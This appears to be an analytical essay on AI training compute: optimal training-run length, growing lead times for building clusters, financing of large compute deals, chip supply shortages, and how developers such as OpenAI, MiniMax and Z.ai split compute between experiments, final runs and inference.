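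SemiAnalysis has good contacts in the chip industry, but it gave no evidence for the claim, and neither OpenAI nor Nvidia seems to have responded. Its account is still the more plausible one, because reinforcement learning gains the most from the new racks, while pretraining can still be done on older chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, GPT-6 Astra may be the first OpenAI model pretrained on Blackwell at this scale, more than two years after Nvidia launched that generation.

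### The waiting problem

A developer that has to finish a training run by a fixed date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out which start date gives the most compute for the money.

Let technology improve at a continuous rate g, so that a dollar buys e^(gt) times as much computing speed after t years. A run of length L that ends at date T starts at T − L, and the developer keeps the same chips throughout. The compute per dollar is the speed on the starting date multiplied by the length of the run:

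compute = constant × e^(g(T − L)) × L

Since T is fixed, this is proportional to L × e^(−gL). Its derivative with respect to L is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is positive while L is below 1/g and negative above it. The best length is therefore

L = 1/g

A run longer than the best length would finish with less compute than one that started later on better technology. A best length of 15 months corresponds to technology that improves 2.2-fold a year (g = 0.8), and a best length of 9 months corresponds to 3.8-fold a year (g = 1.33).

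The next table shows how much a developer loses by choosing another length, as a percentage of the best result possible by the same deadline.

| Length of run | If 9 months is best | If 15 months is best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 65 | 45 |
| 6 months | 93 | 73 |
| 9 months | 100 | 90 |
| 12 months | 96 | 98 |
| 15 months | 86 | 100 |
| 24 months | 50 | 88 |

The result changes little when a run is somewhat shorter or longer than the best length. If nine months is best, a six-month run achieves only 7 percent less and has three fewer months in which something can go wrong. Going from three months to nine triples the chip-hours but raises the result by only about half, because the longer run has to start six months earlier with worse technology. Longer runs were therefore never an easy way to get another tenfold increase in compute.

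### Where the limit comes from

The answer depends on what improves during the wait. Sevilla and colleagues used estimates from 2022 and earlier for the first four rows below. The last row uses Epoch AI's later estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold.

| What improves | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
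| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, later estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The limit fell from about 15 months to about 9 mainly because Epoch AI now thinks algorithms improve faster. Sevilla and colleagues had called the rate of algorithmic improvement the biggest uncertainty in their model, and had taken it from work on image recognition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from 2026, collects three estimates for language models that range from just under threefold to fourfold a year. At fourfold, the best length for a run falls to about seven months.

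Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of its later estimate because a developer can add new chips during a run and so doesn't have to delay the start to use next year's money. Algorithms are harder to replace, since a developer usually fixes the model's main design at the beginning.

The formula also assumes that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents them has a reason to wait longer and then use many more chips for a short time, provided the cloud company has enough available.

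### How well the model describes real decisions

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme at Epoch AI, tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, so it exceeded only the strictest limit, which was 5.4 months at the time. But developers did not seem to have worked out the best time to start. On average, the runs used chips that had come out two and a half years earlier, and so got about half as much compute per dollar as the best hardware offered. The larger runs used chips that were about three years old.

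The post identifies two weak assumptions in the model. Developers can reuse their chips after a run, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes less money than the model implies. Hardware also improves in jumps, and most runs are too short to overlap with one. Between jumps, only algorithms improve, and threefold growth from algorithms alone gives a best run length of about 11 months.

When a new generation is close, waiting for it yields more compute by the deadline only if (L − d) × k is greater than L, where L is the number of months left, d is the wait in months, and k is the new chips' performance per dollar relative to the current ones. In late 2024, a GB200 offered about 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, so a developer with nine months left should have waited for it only if the wait was shorter than about four months. A three-month delay, like the one reported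 for Blackwell, could easily make the wait too long. Developers that already owned H100s had even less reason to wait.

In a reply to the post, a researcher at Epoch AI defended the model as an upper limit but accepted that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see as a run continues against the attention and customers they could lose by releasing late. This would usually lead them to end a run well before the nine-month limit.

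Training runs have still been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time for 38 frontier language models released since 2020 grew 1.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, runs would reach the limit in May 2027. The range for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, because the limit itself could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months.

Extrapolated back from May 2027, the trend implies training runs of about seven months by the time OpenAI released Astra. The known dates for that model fit a run of three to six months, which is somewhat shorter, so developers may already be choosing to stop early.

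Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The share since 2020 looks smaller, at about a fifth on a logarithmic scale, because run length grew 1.4-fold a year while compute grew fivefold. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would therefore slow to about 3.6-fold a year, rather than the 2.6-fold implied by the breakdown since 2018. A tenfold increase would then take 22 months instead of 17.

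## Whether lead times grow with cluster size

Once training runs stop getting longer, developers can enlarge them only with more chips or better ones. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that getting more chips would take longer as the scale increased.

Nobody knows how much a far larger investment in AI would earn, so according to the article, investors will fund growth in roughly tenfold steps and check the results of each before paying for the next. The hardware for each step also takes time to obtain. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Epoch AI's best guess was that lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in compute. As lead times grow, investors wait longer for results, and growth slows.

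The claim concerns a developer's compute stock, not the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of their chips. This growth can't last long. If the largest run uses 10 percent of the stock and grows fivefold a year while the stock grows threefold, the largest run will need 28 percent of the stock after two years and 46 percent after three, unless runs also get longer.

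### From rented chips to new fabs

Epoch AI estimated the wait at each level of investment. A fab is a chip factory.

| What the developer needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero | Cloud companies take reservations days ahead |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Meta waited 6 months for 10,000 more A100s |
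| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | Typical build times |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | Large US power plants took 2 to 6 years |
| More machines in existing fabs | $30 billion | 2 years | Machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive |
| New fabs | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years | About 3 years of construction in Arizona, plus permits |

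A year per tenfold increase is an average over very uneven steps. A straight line fitted to the table's midpoints, excluding rented chips, gives about 14 months per tenfold increase, or about 10 months if new fabs are also excluded. The step from a $3 billion data centre to a $30 billion fab upgrade adds only about half a year, while the next tenfold step adds two and a half years. Much of the predicted delay therefore depends on the estimate for new fabs.

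That estimate is also the vaguest, because Epoch AI starts counting when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for a fab and stops somewhere between the first chips and full production. Permits could add years to the construction time. Federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected them to be less of an obstacle now.

Near its end, the article suggests that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold step "instead of 8 months", as if eight months had been the main estimate. It doesn't explain the difference, and the table fits an increase of a year per step better.

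### The trillion-dollar cluster

Epoch AI's example starts from OpenAI, which it thought had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. It took the growth rate from OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, or 2.2-fold. At that rate, $15 billion becomes $1 trillion in

ln(1000 / 15) / ln 2.2 = 5.3 years,

or around the end of 2030. Epoch AI says that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035 because the delays accumulate.

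One can reproduce its date by assuming that each 2.2-fold increase starts only after the previous one is complete. A 2.2-fold increase is 0.34 of an order of magnitude, so each takes 0.34 years, or about four months, longer than the one before.

| Value of the compute stock | Every step takes a year | Each step takes four months longer |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | September 2025 | September 2025 |
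| $33 billion | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| $73 billion | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| $160 billion | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| $351 billion | September 2029 | September 2031 |
| $773 billion | September 2030 | Early 2034 |
| $1 trillion | End of 2030 | End of 2034 |

The last date moves to 2032 if lead times grow by four months per tenfold increase, and to 2033 if they grow by eight.

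The result depends even more on whether each step has to wait for the last. Suppose the company places its orders on the original schedule, without waiting. With growth of g a year, an order placed after t years is g^t times as large as today's and takes t × log₁₀ g years longer to arrive. It therefore arrives after t × (1 + log₁₀ g) years, and yearly growth falls from g to

g^(1 / (1 + log₁₀ g))

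For g = 2.2 this is 1.8. The trillion-dollar cluster then arrives in late 2032, about two years late instead of four. More than half of the delay in Epoch AI's example comes from waiting, so investors' behaviour matters at least as much as the time it takes to build a fab.

### Whether investors wait for results

Epoch AI had good reasons to expect caution. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a cluster a thousand times larger would cost around $10 trillion. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers did not take the figure seriously.

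But investors in the largest deals since then don't appear to have waited for one step to pay off before funding the next. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, announced in November 2025, when the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion for Google TPUs that Anthropic will lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres to house Anthropic's systems. They arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, and made the data centre loans before construction.

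The lenders will release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks are delivered. This resembles the step-by-step funding that Epoch AI predicted in 2025, but the lenders can't reconsider after seeing what the first racks have earned.

The lenders did ask for protection against the uncertainty. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. Part of that difference is because holders of the unguaranteed debt are also the last to be repaid. Google similarly supports the data centre leases. Without two large suppliers willing to take on the risk, lenders might have waited longer before lending.

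The deal was also much smaller than a tenfold step. Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to an internal OpenAI memo cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the TPUs add a little over one gigawatt. Investors seem to avoid enormous leaps, as Epoch AI expected, but they fund smaller, overlapping steps. They can do this because they can learn about returns before a cluster is finished. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, while most of the new capacity was still unbuilt.

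OpenAI also signs contracts well ahead of its needs. In The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, the company says it reached its 2029 target several years early and contracted three of the 10 gigawatts in 90 days. Most of that capacity can't be running yet, because OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It has also paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway, so some commitments can still be changed.

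Money could become a tighter limit later. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Further growth would then depend more on outside lenders. According to The Information's account of a panel, capital is already the primary bottleneck. The panellists came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and would notice a shortage of money early. Huang has estimated, according to the same account, that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, going from OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts to 12 would cost about $500 billion.

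### Constraints that more sites can't solve

A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, near the low end of the range in Epoch AI's table. Within a site, adding more capacity also takes longer. Abilene's capacity grows eightfold between its first opening and the estimated date of its last, a rate of about 15 months per tenfold increase. Colossus 2 grew at a similar pace after its first chips came online.

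These figures seem to support the estimate of a year per tenfold increase, but a developer can build at several sites at once. Anthropic's five data centres have different builders and power connections, so work on one doesn't have to finish before work on another starts. A developer's total compute can therefore grow much faster than the compute at any one site. Some estimates for single sites have also become more optimistic. In 2025 Epoch AI used Meta's Hyperion, then expected in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of a lead time of four to five years. Its dashboard now shows Hyperion reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, although the date given in 2025 may have referred to a later phase.

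Building at more sites doesn't relieve a shortage of something that every site needs from the same few suppliers. In 2026 the main such shortage was of chips. C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and Broadcom, told shareholders in June that supply would fall short of demand for several years, according to Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*. SK Hynix, a memory maker, predicted lead times as far out as 2028. Thubron's *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"* reports that the shortages extend to power and factory equipment, and that permit delays and a lack of workers are holding up TSMC's plans in the United States.

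Chip makers benefit from the impression that their products are scarce, but TSMC is also spending heavily on the assumption that demand will last. Techzine's *TSMC expects AI chip shortage to persist for years* puts its 2026 capital spending near the top of a range that ends at $56 billion. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news report, says that TSMC is building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, and that its forecast of the equipment it needs nearly doubled in six months.

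If that is right, TSMC had planned for only about half of what it now wants. The caution that Epoch AI expected from AI investors may have been stronger among chip makers, who would be left with idle factories if demand collapsed. Epoch AI estimates that machines ordered in mid-2026 would add to output around mid-2028, and that a fab started that year would not be fully productive until 2030 or 2031. Fabs already under construction should open sooner.

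The shortage also came earlier than the table suggests, because the table matches constraints to a single developer's investment. No developer has spent $300 billion on compute, but fabs serve the whole industry, whose capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The table also omits high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, these were the bottlenecks in 2025, rather than logic dies, the processors themselves.

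### Whether growth has slowed

Yearly growth in the computing capacity of chips sold slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since. That is consistent with chip production running into constraints that take longer to relieve, but 2023 is a poor baseline because most of that year's growth came from a single successful product meeting a sudden rise in demand after ChatGPT. In Epoch AI's sales data, combined sales of Nvidia chips and Google TPUs rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later, and the H100 and H200 accounted for nearly nine tenths of the increase.

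Today's rate looks ordinary compared with the longer trend. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Higher spending and better chips can explain the current rate without longer lead times. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 49 percent more performance than the year before, which together imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49).

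Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by July 2026. Other suppliers were still speeding up, and Epoch AI reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters.

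OpenAI's compute growth has not slowed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The article on lead times assumed 2.2-fold growth even before any slowdown, so its forecast for OpenAI, which it used as an example, was too low in the first year.

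This growth depends on a rising share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, a 20 percent share would reach 80 percent by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth after such a point would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. So the leading developers' growth will have to slow within a few years unless chip production grows faster, whether or not lead times get longer.

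### What 2027 and 2028 could show

The formula for overlapping orders gives a rough estimate of the slowdown to look for. If lead times start to grow by a year for each tenfold increase in compute, 2.5-fold annual growth in new capacity should fall to about 1.9-fold. But the table measures investment in dollars, and spending grows more slowly than compute. Applying the formula to the 70 percent growth in spending, and then adding the usual gain in performance per dollar, gives 2.3-fold growth. Nobody could reliably distinguish that from 2.5-fold growth in a year or two of sales data, so only a fairly strong version of the argument can be tested by the end of 2028.

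| Measure | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity sold worldwide, 2027 and 2028 | Average growth below twofold a year | Average growth of 2.5-fold or more |
| OpenAI's data centre power, end of 2027 | 8 gigawatts or less | About 12 gigawatts |
| Largest sites | Hyperion and Cedar Rapids open well after January 2028 | Both open on time |

The growth figures should be averages over both years, because the first large Rubin sales could raise growth for a few quarters and hide an underlying slowdown. The 12-gigawatt figure is Epoch AI's interpretation of an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Outside forecasts estimate that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so reaching 12 would mean roughly doubling its power in a year. Ending 2027 at 8 gigawatts would be a clear slowdown from the tripling of 2024 and 2025.

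The dates of the largest sites are weaker evidence, since one building can be late without the whole industry slowing down. If Hyperion opens on time, the record cluster size will have grown just under threefold a year since Colossus 1 opened, compared with 3.3-fold a year up to mid-2026. Epoch AI allows an error of three months either way on such dates, so only a longer delay would matter much.

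Slow growth would support the argument only if buyers still wanted more chips than they could get. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in 2026, which suggests that supply was the limit. If growth fell below twofold and rental prices fell too, weak demand would be the better explanation.

The difference between growth in 2027 and growth in 2028 may be the most informative result. Machines that TSMC ordered during the 2026 shortage should start adding to output in 2028. If growth dips in 2027 and recovers in 2028, the shortage was a delay caused by a low forecast. If growth slows again in 2028 even with the new machines running and prices still high, Epoch AI was probably right that each larger step takes longer.

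## How developers divide their compute

OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing capacity at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023. Its largest known training run in those two years, for GPT-4.5, used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's and probably ended in September 2024. Most of the chips that OpenAI added later went to other work. The final training run usually uses a small part of a developer's total compute.

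Estimates of how developers use their chips separate inference from research and development (R&D). Inference here means running models for customers. R&D consists of final training runs and experiments. "Experiments" is a loose label for small test runs, synthetic data generation, basic research, and models that a company trains but never releases. Some of this work also involves running a model to produce text, but it counts as R&D because it doesn't serve customers.

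### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute budget in 2024. OpenAI owned few chips that year, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used. The Information and The New York Times reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into a single R&D figure of $5 billion.

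Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. This window starts later than the budget year because a model comes out some months after its training. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, Epoch AI estimated the cost from the training cluster, at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the total FLOP. The middle column and the last row below are calculated from Epoch AI's ranges.

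| GPT-4.5's final run | Low (10th percentile) | Middle | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3 |
| Cost, if all three inputs are at this level | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

At 35 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the middle values of these inputs give a new estimate of 2.3e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5's compute, 11 times GPT-4's. Even the low values give 1.1e26 FLOP, well above the 6.4e25 in Epoch AI's list of models. The cluster evidence therefore supports what OpenAI's staff said about a tenfold increase.

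The other models were much cheaper. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, which would have cost roughly $17 million to $85 million at the middle price and the same utilisation. For reasoning models such as o1 and o3, it assumed that the extra training took 1 to 30 percent of the compute used to train their base models. The final runs together cost about $500 million, or a tenth of R&D. About two thirds of OpenAI's compute budget went to experiments, a quarter to inference and 7 percent to final runs.

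The final runs' share depends partly on how OpenAI recorded its research costs. If it was spreading them over three years, R&D comes to $6 billion and the share falls to 8 percent. If it recorded the full cost in 2024, the share rises to 12 percent. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter are projections. The figures also seem to leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Including it would make inference a larger part of the total.

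The price of chip time is also uncertain. Epoch AI's later estimates of OpenAI's chip stock imply an average of about 214,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, if the stock grew steadily. With that many chips, OpenAI's $6.8 billion compute bill comes to about $3.60 per chip-hour, more than the highest price Epoch AI used for the final runs. OpenAI may have had more chips than Epoch AI later estimated, or the bill may have covered other services too. In the second case, the final runs would have taken about 16 percent of R&D chip time.

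None of these changes would make final runs the main use of R&D compute. Even if every input were at the high end of Epoch AI's ranges, the final runs would have cost about $1.7 billion, a third of R&D. But the experiments' share is less certain than it looks, because it is what remains after subtracting the cost of the released models. If OpenAI had abandoned a very large run in 2024, the run's cost would be counted together with that of thousands of small tests.

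### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these disclosures to repeat the estimate.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
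| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Here the R&D totals come from company accounts, and the uncertainty is mostly in the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 1e24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on chips rated at 9.89e14 FLOP per second and used at 25 percent utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million.

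When utilisation is lower, the same FLOP takes more hours, so final runs account for a higher share of compute. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. The geometric midpoints of those ranges differ by a factor of about three, which would change the estimated cost of that stage by the same factor.

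MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure underestimates the share for the rest of the company, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's share may be too high because its R&D total leaves out the hardware it owns.

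All three figures are shares of spending, and the shares of computation are probably higher. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix a failed job, but engineers try hard to keep them busy during a final run. If final runs reached 35 percent utilisation and experiments only 20 percent, a final run that took a tenth of the spending would account for about 16 percent of the FLOP.

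The estimates make it unlikely that OpenAI's low share in 2024 was peculiar to that company. Companies behind the frontier may still need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked for others or train on the output of other companies' models. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, though, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

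### How much compute each developer had

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay for installation. The table gives the results, along with Epoch AI's estimates for four other developers. The last column is a calculation of how large a run each developer could have done by using every chip for 95 days, the length of GPT-4's run, with 16-bit numbers and 35 percent utilisation.

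| Developer | End of | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Largest possible run, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | 103,000 | not given | 14 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 386,000 | 276,000 to 485,000 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 236 |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 214 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 161 |
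| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 135 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2025 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 83 |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could not have done a training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute in the time GPT-4 took to train before about June 2025, even if it had devoted all its compute to that run. Using 8-bit numbers would have made this possible around the end of 2024.

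OpenAI's figures are among the better supported. Epoch AI checked them by also estimating the stock from OpenAI's cloud bills. This gave 1.64 million for 2025, close to the figure in the table, and 506,000 for 2024, about a third higher than the table's figure.

Anthropic's figure relies on a rival's estimate, the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain why the two ratios differ. The estimate is still plausible, because Amazon's campus in Indiana alone gave Anthropic about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

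Epoch AI had to guess how much of their parent companies' compute DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs received. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share was between a third and two thirds. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Because of these guesses, the ranking of the top three could easily be wrong.

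### A 1e27 run at the start of 2025

Josh You of Epoch AI used OpenAI as an example to explain to Transformer why nobody had yet trained a model with 1e27 FLOP. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and said a 1e27 FLOP run would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more. He also said that scaling GPT-4's pretraining a hundredfold would take 800,000 H100s running for months. Transformer concluded that a single run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which Josh You said would be "pretty irresponsible".

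At 16-bit precision and 35 percent utilisation, 200,000 H100s perform 6.9e19 FLOP per second, so they would need 167 days to reach 1e27 FLOP. In 95 days, the length of GPT-4's training run, they would reach 5.7e26 FLOP, or 27 times GPT-4's compute. With 8-bit precision and the same utilisation, they could perform 1e27 FLOP in 84 days.

The table shows how many H100s each run would need to finish in 90 to 100 days at the same utilisation. The last two columns use the number for 95 days.

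| Run | Number format | H100s needed | Share of 500,000 chips | Share of 386,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP | 8-bit | 167,000 to 186,000 | 35% | 46% |
| 1e27 FLOP | 16-bit | 334,000 to 372,000 | 70% | 91% |
| 2.1e27 FLOP (100 times GPT-4) | 8-bit | 351,000 to 390,000 | 74% | 96% |
| 2.1e27 FLOP (100 times GPT-4) | 16-bit | 702,000 to 780,000 | 148% | 191% |

Josh You estimated that a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need 800,000 H100s, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. The size of the runs explains about a factor of two of this fourfold difference, since 1e27 FLOP is only 48 times GPT-4's compute. The other factor of two probably comes from the number format or the length of the run. He got 800,000 by multiplying GPT-4's 25,000 A100s by 100 and dividing by about three, because an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100. That calculation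 assumes the same 16-bit arithmetic and training time as GPT-4. For 1e27 FLOP, 200,000 chips are enough only with 8-bit numbers or a run of five to six months, which may be why he called that count a minimum.

His argument holds for either number format. Transformer cites an estimate that inference took 44 percent of OpenAI's compute, which would leave about 280,000 of the 500,000 chips for R&D. With 16-bit numbers, a three-month run to 1e27 would have needed more than 280,000 chips. With 8-bit numbers, it would have used about 63 percent of the R&D chips and left little for experiments. If OpenAI had only 386,000 H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI now estimates, even the 8-bit run would have used more than four fifths of its R&D chips.

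### What one site could do by late 2025

Lee's estimate for Microsoft's Atlanta site is equivalent to 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. At that rate, the site could have repeated the training run for Grok 4, the largest with a public estimate in late 2025, in about a month. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have taken a little over four months.

Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than double Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, enough for a hundredfold run in about two months. He also expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, but it has since fallen behind schedule.

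A site's owner may not want all of its capacity for training. In May 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out part of both Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to the stock market filing that Willison quotes. Epoch AI says Anthropic took over all of the first Colossus, where xAI had trained Grok-3.

OpenAI's largest training runs have used a shrinking share of its stock of AI chips. On the middle estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 63,000 H100s in mid-2024, or about 30 percent of the roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had then. The share is between 20 and 50 percent over Epoch AI's range of cluster sizes. GPT-6 Astra used 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 253,000 H100s. If OpenAI's stock kept growing fourfold a year, it reached about 3.5 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, and Astra's run used around 7 percent of it.

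OpenAI could not have given Astra the other 93 percent, because those chips were spread over many sites. But Astra's low share makes it hard to argue that OpenAI was short of compute overall. The limits on Astra's size were more likely the number of chips in one place and the value of the work the other chips were doing.

### Why experiments come before a large run

A large final run commits a cluster for months to a design that engineers can't easily change once training starts. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a company wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a run that large. Because loss falls predictably as compute increases, developers can use small models to find which design is likely to work better at full size. With the compute needed for one final run, a developer can try a hundred ideas at a hundredth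 of the scale.

Experiments are also easier to schedule than record runs. A small run fits on a few thousand chips at almost any site, and a developer can stop it when customers need the capacity. This lets developers do useful research on chips that are too scattered for a record run.

The case for devoting 90 percent of R&D compute to experiments is less obvious. That split leaves a developer with a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs, so the experiments would have to make each operation ten times as valuable just to match what all of the compute could have done with the old methods. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes just over two years, and some of it comes from ideas that other companies publish.

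So the experiments probably use more compute than they save on a single model. They can make up the difference over several models, because each improvement also helps every later run, and some make models cheaper to serve. Many experiments also produce gains that a larger pretraining run would not, such as better reasoning, which is partly why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

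Grok 4 may show what happens when a company spends relatively more on the training run than on research. Transformer reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any other model at the time but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Nobody has published xAI's spending on experiments, so this is only a plausible reading of one model's results.

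### Customers compete with training

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Each cost about $8 billion, and inference accounted for most of the increase in spending. R&D still had far more chips than before because computing got cheaper. Epoch AI puts R&D's share at around 900,000 H100-equivalents, compared with perhaps 285,000 a year earlier if chips were divided in the same proportions as spending.

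These numbers give a rough idea of how large a training run OpenAI could have done in 2025. If its stock of compute grew steadily and half of it was used for R&D at 35 percent utilisation, R&D used about 4.9e27 FLOP that year. A single run using a tenth of that would have had 23 times GPT-4's training compute. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed 43 percent of the R&D total, several times the share that final training runs took in 2024.

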